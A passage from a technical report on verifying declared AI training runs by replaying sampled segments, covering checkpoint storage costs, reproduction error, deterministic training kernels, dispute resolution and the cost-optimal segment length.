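Weights change little from one checkpoint to the next, so a developer could store only the changes. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpointing for the later stages of training, cites several methods of this general kind. Delta-DNN uses the similarity between the numbers in neighbouring versions of a network, and ExCP compresses the weights and the optimizer's averages together.

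For replay, the inspector must recover the state that training continued from. Lossless compression guarantees this. Lossy compression discards some detail, so an honest replay would start from slightly different numbers and the inspector would need a looser tolerance. A developer could avoid this by loading the compressed checkpoint and continuing training from it, so that training and replay start from the same numbers. But any damage from the compression would then end up in the final model.

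#### Keeping hashes and recomputing the rest

The developer could store every tenth checkpoint and only the hashes of the nine in between. When the inspector draws a segment that starts from a checkpoint that wasn't stored, someone retrains from the stored checkpoint before it and checks that the result matches the hash. This works only if training is bitwise reproducible.

For the illustrative run, keeping only every tenth checkpoint would save about $1.3 million in storage but add almost $22 million in recomputation. Storing a checkpoint for six months costs $1,440, while recomputing one segment costs $167,000. A randomly drawn segment starts on average 4.5 segments after the last stored checkpoint, so 29 draws would require recomputing about 130 extra segments.

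With shorter segments, the result reverses. If the run had 10,000 segments of 100 steps, storing all the checkpoints would cost $14.4 million. Storing every tenth would cost $1.44 million, and recomputing 130 of these segments would add about $2.2 million. That would save more than $10 million, but if making the training bitwise reproducible slowed the whole run by 7%, the extra cost would cancel the saving.

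Hashing also takes time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that hashes fine-tuning in blocks so a secure processor can check them later. Bigger blocks meant fewer hashes and less to store. The slowdown also shrank relative to training time as the models got bigger.

#### Deleting what the inspector didn't draw

SciCheck's scientist deletes the undrawn segments after each pass through the data (an epoch). For the networks of about 300,000 parameters, this reduced the peak storage as follows:

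| Network | Every checkpoint | One epoch at a time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2,312 MB | 140 MB | 17 times |
| Cats and dogs | 292 MB | 60 MB | 5 times |
| Digits | 697 MB | 74 MB | 9 times |

Each run had 25 epochs, so the reduction could be at most 25-fold. It was smallest for the cats-and-dogs network because that run had few segments, so the ten sampled segments made up a large part of what was left.

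A language model may train on most of its data only once, so the developer of the illustrative run would need some other schedule for drawing segments, such as every ten days. The developer would then store at most 100 recent checkpoints plus the records for the drawn segments, or about 1.7 PB instead of 12 PB. At $20 per TB-month, this storage would cost less than $150,000.

The developer must not be able to tell when the draws have run out, so the inspector would have to select each segment independently with a fixed probability.

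Deletion also prevents the inspector from going back to investigate a new claim, such as one a whistleblower makes a year later about week six. The low-compute tests that Baker and colleagues want to run on every segment would have to happen before the developer deletes anything. After deletion, the inspector can still use the committed hashes alone to confirm that each segment ends where the next one starts.

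A government seems to have little reason to accept these limits on a run of this size to save about $1.3 million. Deletion makes more sense when the checkpoints are close together or the model is sparse, because storage is then a much larger share of the cost.

### Time lost to saving

Writing a 12 TB checkpoint every 2.4 hours averages 1.4 GB per second, which is very little for a large cluster. The runs in Lockwood's survey copied their checkpoints to shared storage at 50 to 200 GB per second. At those speeds, copying a checkpoint from the illustrative run would take one to four minutes.

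Saving checkpoints uses more chip time if training has to wait for each save. If all 34,700 chips stood idle for four minutes in every segment, the run would use 2.8% more chip time, almost as much as replaying 29 segments. Developers avoid most of this with asynchronous saving. The program quickly copies the state to ordinary memory or local drives, and training continues while the copy moves to shared storage.

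Even the quick copy can overlap with training. For most of a step, the program only reads the weights to compute the gradient, and it changes them at the end. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a system that copies the weights while they are unchanged, so the next step can begin before the checkpoint is fully copied.

Lockwood describes a run that trained a model with 800 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes and typically took 3.6 minutes to write each one. It was therefore writing in the background 9% of the time, and almost all of the 40 runs stayed below 10%. But VAST Data could observe only its own storage systems, not the chips, so these figures don't measure how long training paused.

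*From Detection to Recovery* reports that chip activity dipped every time the machines wrote a checkpoint, even though the run used asynchronous saving. Each machine wrote about 20 GB, and their combined write speed peaked at 31 to 43 GB per second. Assuming eight GPUs per machine, one checkpoint was about 1.3 TB and took 30 to 40 seconds to write. Even if the chips were idle during those seconds, the run lost only about half a percent of its time.

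For the illustrative run, a pause of six seconds per segment seems reasonable. These pauses take up 0.07% of the run, or 58,000 chip-hours, and cost $116,000. If the developer was going to save at that moment anyway, verification adds no pause.

### Saving after every step

Saving checkpoints frequently can slow training considerably. *Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, measured the effect of saving after every step while training a small language model on four machines. A step normally took 1.77 seconds. Pausing training for each save made it 9.5 times slower. Asynchronous saving was still 8.45 times slower, because each save had to finish before the next could start. Splitting the checkpoint among the four machines reduced the slowdown to 3.5 times. Larger clusters can share the work among more machines, and in a simulation of Llama 3 405B, saving after every step added 28% to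 step time.

Their own system, Checkmate, avoids the pause by building the checkpoint somewhere else. In large training runs, many groups of chips process different data and then exchange gradients over the network, so that all of them make the same update. Checkmate works like this:

1. The training machines tag the final version of each gradient as they exchange it.
2. The network switches send a copy of the tagged gradients to a separate group of ordinary servers without AI chips, called the shadow cluster.
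3. The shadow cluster, which holds its own copy of the weights and optimizer averages, applies the same update.

After each step, the shadow cluster has a complete, current checkpoint, and the AI chips haven't had to stop. In a test with 12 training machines and four shadow servers, training was about as fast as without checkpoints. Using simulations, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that a shadow cluster for Llama 3 405B would need 166,000 server-hours and would cut the chip time lost to saving and crashes from over 300,000 hours to 4,367. The test used far fewer machines than the thousands in a frontier run.

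For verification, this would remove the pauses as an objection to short segments, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of storage. Keeping all one million checkpoints of the illustrative run for six months would take 12 million TB and cost $1.44 billion, more than eight times the cost of the run. The shadow copy may also differ slightly from the real one, because ordinary processors and AI chips can round differently. A replay that started from the shadow copy would inherit those differences.

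### Moving the records to the inspector

Only the drawn segments have to go to the trusted cluster. For 29 of them, the checkpoints come to 464 TB and the training data to about 2 TB. AWS charges $0.02 per GB to move data between two of its American regions, so moving all of it would cost about $9,300. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, the transfer would take a little over ten hours. The developer could also deliver everything on 16 hard drives, which may be preferable when the files contain the developer's most valuable secrets. If training is bitwise reproducible, the inspector can compare hashes instead of the weights from the end of each segment, which reduces the volume by a quarter.

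Some verification schemes log and move far more data. *OVIG* reports that a competing design stores and sends about 1,149 times as much evidence as its own. A developer would also need much more space to record individual rounding decisions so that other chips can reproduce them.

### Recording network traffic

All of these records come from the developer. An inspector might prefer evidence from a device that the developer doesn't control, such as a tap on the network cables between the machines. The developer's account would then have to match a record of traffic that the developer couldn't edit afterwards.

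The difficulty is the volume. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at around 100 GB per second for each tap between servers, and around 1 TB per second for taps on the connections of individual chips. At 100 GB per second, a single tap fills a terabyte in ten seconds. In 33 hours it would record as much as all 1,000 checkpoints of the illustrative run, and by the end of the 100 days, 72 times as much. With eight chips per server, the cluster would need more than 4,000 of these taps. (The links wouldn't be busy all the time, so the real figures would be lower, but not by enough to make full recording practical.)

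Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps to keep random samples or to analyse the traffic as it passes. An inspector could re-run a sampled piece of the computation and compare the result with the tap's record. They call confirming from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program "an unsolved problem".

Watching the edge of the data centre is easier because much less data passes there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic in and out, and gives 100 gigabits per second as a typical speed for one link there. That is 12.5 GB per second, an eighth of the traffic at one of the taps between servers. The device is meant mainly for data centres that serve finished models to customers. It could help catch someone smuggling out the results of a hidden training run, but it wouldn't capture the gradients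 and weights that machines exchange inside the building. The paper suggests adding taps on the internal network to capture those, but they would again have to handle the larger volume of data.

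## Reproduction error and the price of removing it

An inspector who replays training with the right checkpoint, data and random numbers can still get slightly different weights from those the developer recorded. The inspector can allow for this reproduction error, or the developer can train in a way that prevents it. Preventing it makes the check much stricter, but can easily cost more than the replay.

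### Why an honest replay differs

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with three 32-bit numbers, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2:

(0.1 − 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.200000002980

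(0.1 + 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.200000017881

Neither answer is exactly 0.2, because 32 bits can't hold 0.2 exactly. The second is slightly less accurate because the computer has to round 0.3 along the way, and the numbers it can store are further apart near 0.3 than near 0.2. The answers differ by less than one part in ten million, but a training run does a vast number of such sums, and each step builds on the last.

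The order of additions can change even on a single chip. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication, splits its work among thousands of parallel threads. It's often fastest to add each thread's result to the total as soon as it is ready, and the order then depends on which threads finish first. In language models, this happens mostly in the backward pass (the part of a training step that computes gradients), especially for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running the same attention backward pass ten times on one type of chip. The largest differences in individual gradient values averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

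Different types of chip have different numbers of cores, so they divide up the work differently. Donaghy and colleagues list some less obvious causes of reproduction error. To compute a × b + c, some chips round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different types of chip also generate different sequences of random numbers from the same seed.

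The layout of the cluster can also cause reproduction error. If the inspector uses a different number of chips than the original run, the chips may add up the gradients in different groups. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a further problem with sparse models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. When several chips send tokens to the same place at once, the tokens can end up in a different order each time.

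Over a full run, these small errors can produce noticeably different models. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same data order, software version and random seed, and with the software's settings for repeatable results turned on. The three models had similar accuracies, from 89.9% to 90.7%, but their weights differed and they gave noticeably different scores to the same picture.

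### Allowing for the error

The simplest response is to accept differences within a tolerance, which lets the developer train with its usual software at full speed. The inspector still has to find out how large the differences are when the developer is honest, and that calibration would take about 1% of the illustrative run's compute.

A tolerance also leaves the developer some room to cheat. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one bad segment passed because its error was just within the tolerance. A developer could also deliberately keep its changes small. A step of the illustrative run uses 20 million tokens, so a 2,000-token document makes up a ten-thousandth of the step's data. Swapping it for an undeclared document would change the average gradient by roughly that proportion. If honest replays on another type of chip differ by more than this, the inspector won't notice the swap.

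Small changes can also add up over the run, because a slightly altered checkpoint that passes becomes the starting point for the next segment. With 1,000 segments, the developer has 1,000 chances to push the weights a little further in the same direction.

How much harm this could do is unclear and depends on the tolerance. With the same chips, layout and software, an honest run and its replay may differ only slightly, and the inspector could then set a very tight tolerance. But Srivastava and colleagues point to several papers in which researchers forged training records by exploiting the tolerance, which suggests that a loose one is risky.

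### The cost of exact results

If the training is bitwise reproducible, the inspector can reject any difference, and the developer can store and hand over hashes instead of some of the weights.

But exact results usually require slower software, and the developer has to use it for the whole run, not just the segments the inspector will sample.

If the software is 5% slower, the illustrative run would need an extra 4.2 million chip-hours, costing $8.3 million. That is more than the $4.8 million cost of replaying 29 segments. The same slowdown would add only about 120,000 chip-hours to the replay.

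Deterministic training, which gives the same bits whenever a run is repeated on the same system, adds to the cost of verification only if the developer wouldn't have trained that way anyway. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, report that it is increasingly standard in the industry. It lets engineers repeat a failure exactly, which helps them find the cause. Google DeepMind used fully deterministic infrastructure to train its first Gemini models. For developers like these, exact replay on the same kind of system might add almost nothing to the cost of training.

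With exact comparison, a single hardware error can make an honest developer fail. Published rates for memory errors go up to about 30 per billion device-hours, which would mean two or three errors over the illustrative run. The chips' error correction should catch most of these, but faults in the arithmetic would add others. If an error did get through, the recorded result would be wrong and no honest replay would match it. The inspector would then need to look at the actual weights or trace the error before accusing anyone.

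### Recording how the developer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get exact results on different types of chip without forcing them all to add in the same order. Their method works like this:

1. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs (64 bits for a 32-bit model) and rounds the result after each layer. Most of the differences between chips are in the last few digits, so rounding removes them.
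2. Sometimes two chips land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, for instance, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded whenever a result was close enough to a boundary for this to happen.
3. The auditor (the inspector's role) repeats the calculation on another chip and follows the log wherever the two would have rounded differently.

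The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA chips (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The tests covered full training of ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning of the language model GPT-2 (117 million). The unoptimized prototype made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The compressed rounding log took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The GPT-2 log took less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the model at every step. But an inspector who replays segments doesn't need a checkpoint at every step, so this comparison overstates the savings.

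The log grows with the amount of data. A GPT-2 step in this experiment processed only 512 tokens, which works out to about 39 KB of log per token. At the same rate, the 20 trillion tokens of the illustrative run would produce a log of about 780 PB, 65 times as large as all 1,000 checkpoints. Storing it for six months at $20 per TB-month would cost about $94 million, more than half the price of the run. The real log would probably be larger, because a trillion-parameter model has far more layer outputs per token than GPT-2.

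The auditor needed almost none of this log. On average, it had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step, out of many millions of logged results. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, the auditor made no corrections, with little effect on the quality of the models. But this made training slower, and nobody has a reliable way to predict which entries are safe to leave out. Unless someone finds one, the method seems impractical for large runs.

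### Fixing the order on every chip

Another approach is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library of operations called RepOps. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order, but lets the chip work on many entries at once, in any order.

For large matrices, this took roughly 30% to 70% longer than NVIDIA's standard software. For small matrices, it took about three times as long, because there weren't enough separate sums to keep the chip busy. The extra time for whole models varied widely:

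| Task | T4 chip | A100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 258% | 312% |
| Training Llama 1B | 374% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 8B with LoRA | not tested | 126% |

The 67% figure is probably the most relevant to large runs, since it comes from training a language model on a data-centre chip. But these tests used one chip at a time and 32-bit arithmetic, while large runs use many chips and mostly 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is much faster. Fixing the order might slow large runs by a different amount.

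At a larger scale, Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of RepOps to train OPEN-1B on 48 H100s. The run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the team checked that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

The fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B understates how much exact reproducibility slows training, because the reproducible software used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its calculations and the ordinary software used 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic in both, the reproducible software was 8.8 times slower on six machines and 12.2 times slower on one. The switch to 8 bits also raised the model's loss (its average prediction error), which by the end of training was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit model trained on the same data with ordinary software.

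Adding gradients in a fixed order across machines also took longer. It took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six. The six-machine figure is high partly because the method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. But the method also sends the full set of gradients in each round of exchanges, and more machines need more rounds, so a cluster of several thousand machines would probably need a different method.

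Hashing added another six seconds to every step, or 21% of the total time on six machines. In the illustrative run, the developer would need only one hash per segment, which would take six seconds every 2.4 hours, or 0.07% of the run. The rest of the slowdown may well shrink too as the software improves.

### Tracing a mismatch to one operation

Exact results also make disputes much cheaper to settle. Arun and colleagues had in mind a customer who gives the same training job to two outside companies and gets different answers. As long as one company is honest, a referee with very little computing power can find out which answer is wrong:

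1. Both companies send hashes of the training state at regular intervals. The referee finds the last hash on which they agree and the next one, on which they differ.
2. The companies re-run the stretch in between and send hashes at closer intervals. They repeat this until only one training step is in dispute.
3. For that step, both companies send a list of hashes covering every operation and its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ.
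4. If the companies disagree about an input or about which operation comes next, the referee can usually settle it from the records. If they agree on these but have different outputs, the referee runs that one operation.

With 20 hashes in each round, both companies re-run less than 6% of the training. With 100, they re-run about 1%. Running the disputed operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

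The scheme at least doubles the original computing, because two companies each do the entire job. But a treaty could use the same procedure only for segments that fail a replay, with the developer and the inspector replacing the two companies. Suppose both have hashes for every 50 steps of a disputed 1,000-step segment. They would each re-run the 50 steps where the disagreement started, then the last two or three. For the illustrative run, that would take about 4,400 chip-hours each and cost less than $9,000.

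This could be valuable to rival governments, because a neutral third country could judge a single matrix multiplication without owning a large cluster, and neither side would have to trust the other's replay. It would also help an honest developer show that a mismatch came from one faulty calculation. The procedure doesn't work if results only have to match within a tolerance, because two honest parties would have different hashes almost from the first step.

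### Exact results on the same kind of chip

Getting exact results slows the computation much less if the inspector uses the same chips, software and layout as the developer. Qiang and colleagues report that most operations in a large training run then already give the same result each time, or can be made to with little loss of speed. The main exception is the attention backward pass.

FlashAttention, the standard software for attention, has a deterministic mode that makes threads add their results in a fixed order, so threads that finish early have to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that the mode reduced the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) reports that the pass took 24% longer in FlashAttention-3 and 19% longer in the newer FlashAttention-4.

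The effect on the whole run is smaller, because the attention backward pass is only part of a step. If the pass took a tenth of each step, making it 24% longer would slow the run by 2.4%. The pass takes a larger share of the step in models that train on very long texts.

Qiang and colleagues reduced the time threads spend waiting by changing the order in which they work. This made the attention backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as in the old deterministic mode. Whole layers of several models ran about 5% faster on average, which the researchers say fits their experience of training on thousands of chips. The old mode had therefore probably been adding at least 5% to the running time in those cases.

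Achanta removed the need for a fixed order. Before adding anything, the program chooses a scale for the gradients. Each thread rounds its result to a whole number on that scale, and the program adds the whole numbers. Whole-number addition involves no rounding, so the order makes no difference and no thread has to wait. The attention backward pass ran slightly faster than it does in the best non-deterministic software. A full training step of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took within 0.5% of the usual time, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. These tests used a single H100, so they didn't include the time needed to add gradients across a cluster.

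The best evidence from a frontier-scale model is in *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with its own and gave each part of the chip a separate place to store its gradients, which the program then added in a fixed order. For the experts, it fixed the order of the tokens before sending them. DeepSeek describes the overhead as "minimal", which is encouraging but too vague to use in a cost estimate.

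Off-the-shelf settings can be much slower than these specialised programs. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that the general deterministic setting in PyTorch, a widely used training library, slows training by 20% to 30%. Replacing the one operation that caused the problem in a small medical model slowed training by only about 1%. Xia and colleagues' slowdowns of 13% to 50% for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model are also much higher than Achanta's result. Most of the slowdown seems to come from using general-purpose software, and a developer with good engineers could probably avoid much of it.

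### Exact results in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce because the program that generates text for training handles many requests at once, which start and finish at different times. Depending on how many are running, the software may choose a different kernel or divide up a sum differently. A model's output for the same question can then change just because the chip was processing more requests.

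*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites tests of a 7-billion-parameter model in which accuracy shifted by up to nine percentage points when the number of requests, the number of chips or the type of chip changed. Some answers differed in length by thousands of tokens.

Batch-invariant kernels solve this by adding numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests are running. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a set in September 2025 and got 1,000 identical answers from an 8-billion-parameter model with an overhead of about 62%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell 56% when even one request in a batch needed an exact result, because all the others had to use the slower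 kernels too.

The program that generates text may also run on a different number of chips than the program that trains on it. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with this by adding partial results in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. The pairs stay the same however many chips share the work.

These overheads could add a lot of computing. Suppose that reinforcement learning takes half as much computing as pre-training, and that half of the reinforcement learning computing goes to generating text. (Both fractions are made up.) An overhead of 34% would then add about 7 million chip-hours, three times as much as replaying 29 pre-training segments.

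Developers have their own reasons to accept this overhead, though, since training works better when the two programs agree about what the model would have written. *DeepSeek-V4* uses batch-invariant kernels for pre-training, later training and everyday use, and describes the overhead of generating text this way as negligible. The figures of 34% to 62% may therefore reflect early versions of the software more than the long-run overhead.

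If the inspector accepts the logged text as it is and replays only the training steps, neither side needs batch-invariant kernels, because the replay uses the same batches as the original run.

### The bill for the illustrative run

The figures below include the slower replay of 29 segments as well as the slower training:

| Approach | Extra chip-hours | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, with calibration on one type of chip | 833,000 | 1% |
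| Exact on the same chips, 0.5% slower | 429,000 | 0.5% |
| Exact on the same chips, 2% slower | 1.7 million | 2.1% |
| Exact on the same chips, 5% slower | 4.3 million | 5.1% |
| Exact on different chips, 67% slower | 57 million | 69% |

Requiring exact results costs less than allowing a tolerance if it slows training by less than about 1%. Even at 2%, a government might prefer exact results despite the extra 880,000 chip-hours (about $1.8 million), because requiring them would remove the developer's room for small changes and make disputes easier to settle.

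A 2% slowdown seems a reasonable guess for a developer that doesn't yet train deterministically but is willing to put some work into its software. That adds 1.7 million chip-hours, or $3.4 million. For a developer that already trains deterministically, the extra cost is close to zero.

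## Choosing the segment length

If the inspector always draws 29 segments, shorter segments reduce the compute needed for the replay but require the developer to keep more checkpoints. A short calculation gives the length with the lowest total cost. It is harder to determine whether an honest replay of that length will still match the record, and whether the inspector should aim for a fixed number of draws.

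### The cheapest length for a fixed number of draws

Replaying one of K segments costs C/K, where C is the cost of the declared run, so k draws cost kC/K. If keeping one checkpoint costs s, keeping all of them costs sK. The total is

kC/K + sK

Doubling K halves the first term and doubles the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

K = √(kC/s)

and the total is then 2√(kCs). (Setting the derivative, s − kC/K², to zero gives the same answer.)

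The illustrative run costs $167 million (C), the check replays 29 segments (k), and storing one checkpoint for six months costs $1,440 (s). The total cost of checking is lowest with about 1,830 segments, each covering about 550 steps, or 79 minutes of training. Replay and storage then cost about $2.6 million each, which together is 3.2% of the cost of the run.

| Segments | Steps per segment | Replay | Storage | Share of the run |
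|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | $9.7 million | $0.7 million | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $4.8 million | $1.4 million | 3.8% |
| 1,830 | 550 | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | 3.2% |
| 4,000 | 250 | $1.2 million | $5.8 million | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | $0.5 million | $14.4 million | 8.9% |

The starting plan of 1,000 segments costs only about $1 million more than the best one. Segments that are too long or too short by a factor of two raise the total cost by a quarter, and a factor of ten makes it five times as large.

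Missing the best interval for crash-recovery saves, as given by the square-root rule, also wastes little time. In the 504-GPU run that *From Detection to Recovery* describes, the developers saved every 81.5 minutes while training on very long texts, although the rule gives a best interval of about an hour. Saving and crashes together took up 1.82% of the time, and would have taken 1.72% at the best interval.

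Because the exact length matters so little, a developer can keep some of the checkpoints it already saves for crash recovery. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the developers of Ling-1T, an open language model with a trillion parameters, used a similar formula and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. At that rate, the illustrative run would produce 3,000 checkpoints. Replay and storage would together come to 3.6% of the run's cost if the developer kept them all, or 3.2%, almost exactly the minimum, if it kept every second one.

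As a share of the run, the minimum is 2√(ks/C). Prices and draws therefore affect it less than one might expect, since a fourfold change in either only doubles or halves it:

| Change to the illustrative run | Segments | Steps per segment | Replay and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,830 | 550 | 3.2% |
| Archive storage at $1 per TB-month | 8,200 | 120 | 0.7% |
| 300 draws, enough to catch a developer that made up 1% of the run | 5,900 | 170 | 10% |
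| Sparse model that takes a tenth of the compute | 580 | 1,700 | 10% |

Archive storage keeps the cost this low only if the developer already saves checkpoints at least every 18 minutes. If training had to pause for six seconds for each additional save, the idle chips would cost $116 per checkpoint, more than the $72 for storing it. The best plan would then use about 5,100 segments and cost 1.1% as much as the run.

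The time it takes to load a checkpoint doesn't affect the best segment length, because with 29 draws the inspector loads 29 starting checkpoints however long the segments are.

The formula would change if the inspector drew single steps, as Xia and colleagues do. With checkpoints 50 steps apart, the inspector would replay an average of 25.5 steps from the preceding checkpoint, including the drawn step. For their 7-billion-parameter model, at 3.46 seconds per step, that takes about 88 seconds per draw, compared with about 10 seconds if checkpoints are five steps apart. For a model with large checkpoints, it seems better to replay the whole segment, which takes about twice as long as reaching one random step but checks all 50.

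### How far an honest replay drifts

Because reproduction error builds up from step to step, longer segments need a looser tolerance unless training is bitwise reproducible.

Jia and colleagues measured the replay error for ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed it as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they replayed one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, it was about 0.96, which means the repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would.

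PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error of a whole repeat to 0.57, but they slowed training considerably and made the model slightly less accurate. For a larger classifier, ResNet-50, they made no difference. Replaying one pass through the data at a time (390 steps) gave a smaller error than the deterministic settings, without slowing anything down.

Jia and colleagues also argue mathematically that if every step adds some independent random noise, the number of paths that training might take grows exponentially with the number of steps. This helps explain why nobody can reproduce a long run exactly on ordinary software. But an inspector can't use it to predict how far apart two sets of weights will be after 550 steps.

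For language models, the published measurements are mostly at the two extremes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares runs of a model with 1 billion parameters that had the same code, settings, random seed and starting weights. After a single step, nearly all of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed, by about 2.5 parts in a million. By the end of a full run, the weights of the repeat had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the original's. (Identical weights would score 1, and two runs with different seeds scored 0.0004.)

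If the difference grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would be about 0.14% after 550 steps, but it could easily grow faster. To set a tolerance, an inspector would need a curve of reproduction error against segment length for a model of frontier size, and nobody seems to have published one.

The drift probably also depends on how far training has progressed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect faded quickly as training went on. That result concerns where whole runs ended up, so it is only indirect evidence about short segments. But *OVIG* also found that honest replays differed most in the early steps.

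One response is to use shorter segments at the start. If segments were 100 steps long for the first 5% of the illustrative run and 550 steps long for the rest, the developer would have to keep about 400 more checkpoints, which would cost about $590,000. The inspector could instead set a separate tolerance for each stage of training. *OVIG* calibrates on early steps and uses the result for the entire run. That protects honest developers from false alarms, but it makes the tolerance looser than necessary for most of the run.

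How strict the check is depends on the size of the tolerance relative to how far the weights move in a segment. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw in honest replays. For the cats-and-dogs network, with segments of only 50 steps, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance the weights moved, depending on the inspector's reference run. At 0.84, a recorded endpoint could be wrong by most of that distance and still pass.

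Longer segments also make a small change harder to detect. One altered step accounts for roughly 1/50 of the movement in a 50-step segment, but only about 1/550 in a 550-step segment. The tolerance for the longer segment is probably also looser.

If honest errors forced the illustrative run to use 100-step segments, replay and ordinary storage would add 8.9% to the run's cost instead of 3.2%, an increase of $9.6 million. Making the training bitwise reproducible would cost less than this increase if it slowed the run by less than about 6%. With archive storage, replay and storage would add only about 0.7% even with 100-step segments, so bitwise reproducibility would save little.

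*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek-V4's training is reproducible from end to end. If a developer's training is already reproducible in this way, error does not limit the segment length, so an inspector with the same kind of chips could choose the length based on cost alone.

### OVIG's test of longer segments

The most detailed published test of segment length, covering both cost and detection, is in *OVIG*. The system is for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the company did the work. It accepts some reproduction error, but it doesn't simply measure the distance between two sets of weights. Each member of the committee does the following:

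1. The member restores the recorded start of a drawn segment and replays the segment, possibly on a different type of chip.
2. The member takes one batch of data and computes its gradient twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the weights that the company recorded.
2. The member compares the two gradients number by number and ranks the differences by size. This gives a profile that includes, for instance, the median difference, the 90th percentile and the maximum.
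3. If any point on the profile is above its limit, the segment fails. The limits are three times what the researchers saw in honest replays.

A single distance combines all the differences into one number, so different patterns of error can look the same. The profile shows typical and extreme differences separately. It is also quick to compute, since a random sample of 200,000 gradient values gives nearly the same profile as all 24.9 million. Sampling cut this part of the check from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

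#### What it costs

For the cost estimates, the researchers fine-tuned 24.9 million of the weights in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using plain gradient descent. They timed each part of the work on a consumer graphics card and used the timings to model a run of a million steps. With five inspectors and 5% of the steps audited, the results were:

| Steps per segment | Segments drawn | Committee time | Total cost (unverified training = 1) |
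|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 337 hours | 16.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 7.7 hours | 1.289 |
| 500 | 100 | 5.1 hours | 1.167 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.7 hours | 1.151 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 4.6 hours | 1.143 |

Storage fell from 90.6 TiB (a TiB is about 10% more than a terabyte) with one-step segments to 46.5 GiB with 2,000-step segments. Each checkpoint is only about 100 MB because the company trains a small part of the model and uses plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages. A checkpoint of the illustrative run is 120,000 times as large.

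The figures imply that the unverified run takes about 32.6 hours. With one-step segments, the company spends about five times that long hashing its records, and the committee spends about ten times that long checking them. With 2,000-step segments, hashing takes almost no time, and nearly all the extra time is spent on replay.

It isn't clear whether the 4.6 hours of committee time cover one inspector or all five. The paper adds them to the run once, as if they covered the whole committee, but its prices fit the 25% overhead that five full replays would cause. It prices the committee's work at $6.20, and the deposits listed alongside imply that the training cost about $24.34. If those prices are right, the total is about 1.26 times the original run with five inspectors and about 1.05 times with one.

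Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log, a competing design, needs 1,149 times as much storage. The researchers estimate that it also has 4.75 times the verification overhead for the same job. Applying these ratios to the figures for 2,000-step segments gives an overhead of about 68% and a log of about 52 TiB.

#### What it catches

The first tests covered ordinary cheating, such as leaving out part of each batch, reusing old gradients or secretly using less precise arithmetic. The researchers tampered with 200 of 1,000 segments, using segment lengths from one step to 4,000. The gradient check caught every tampered segment and rejected no honest ones. This tampering was fairly easy to detect, though, since with one-step segments it exceeded the limits by an average factor of at least 700.

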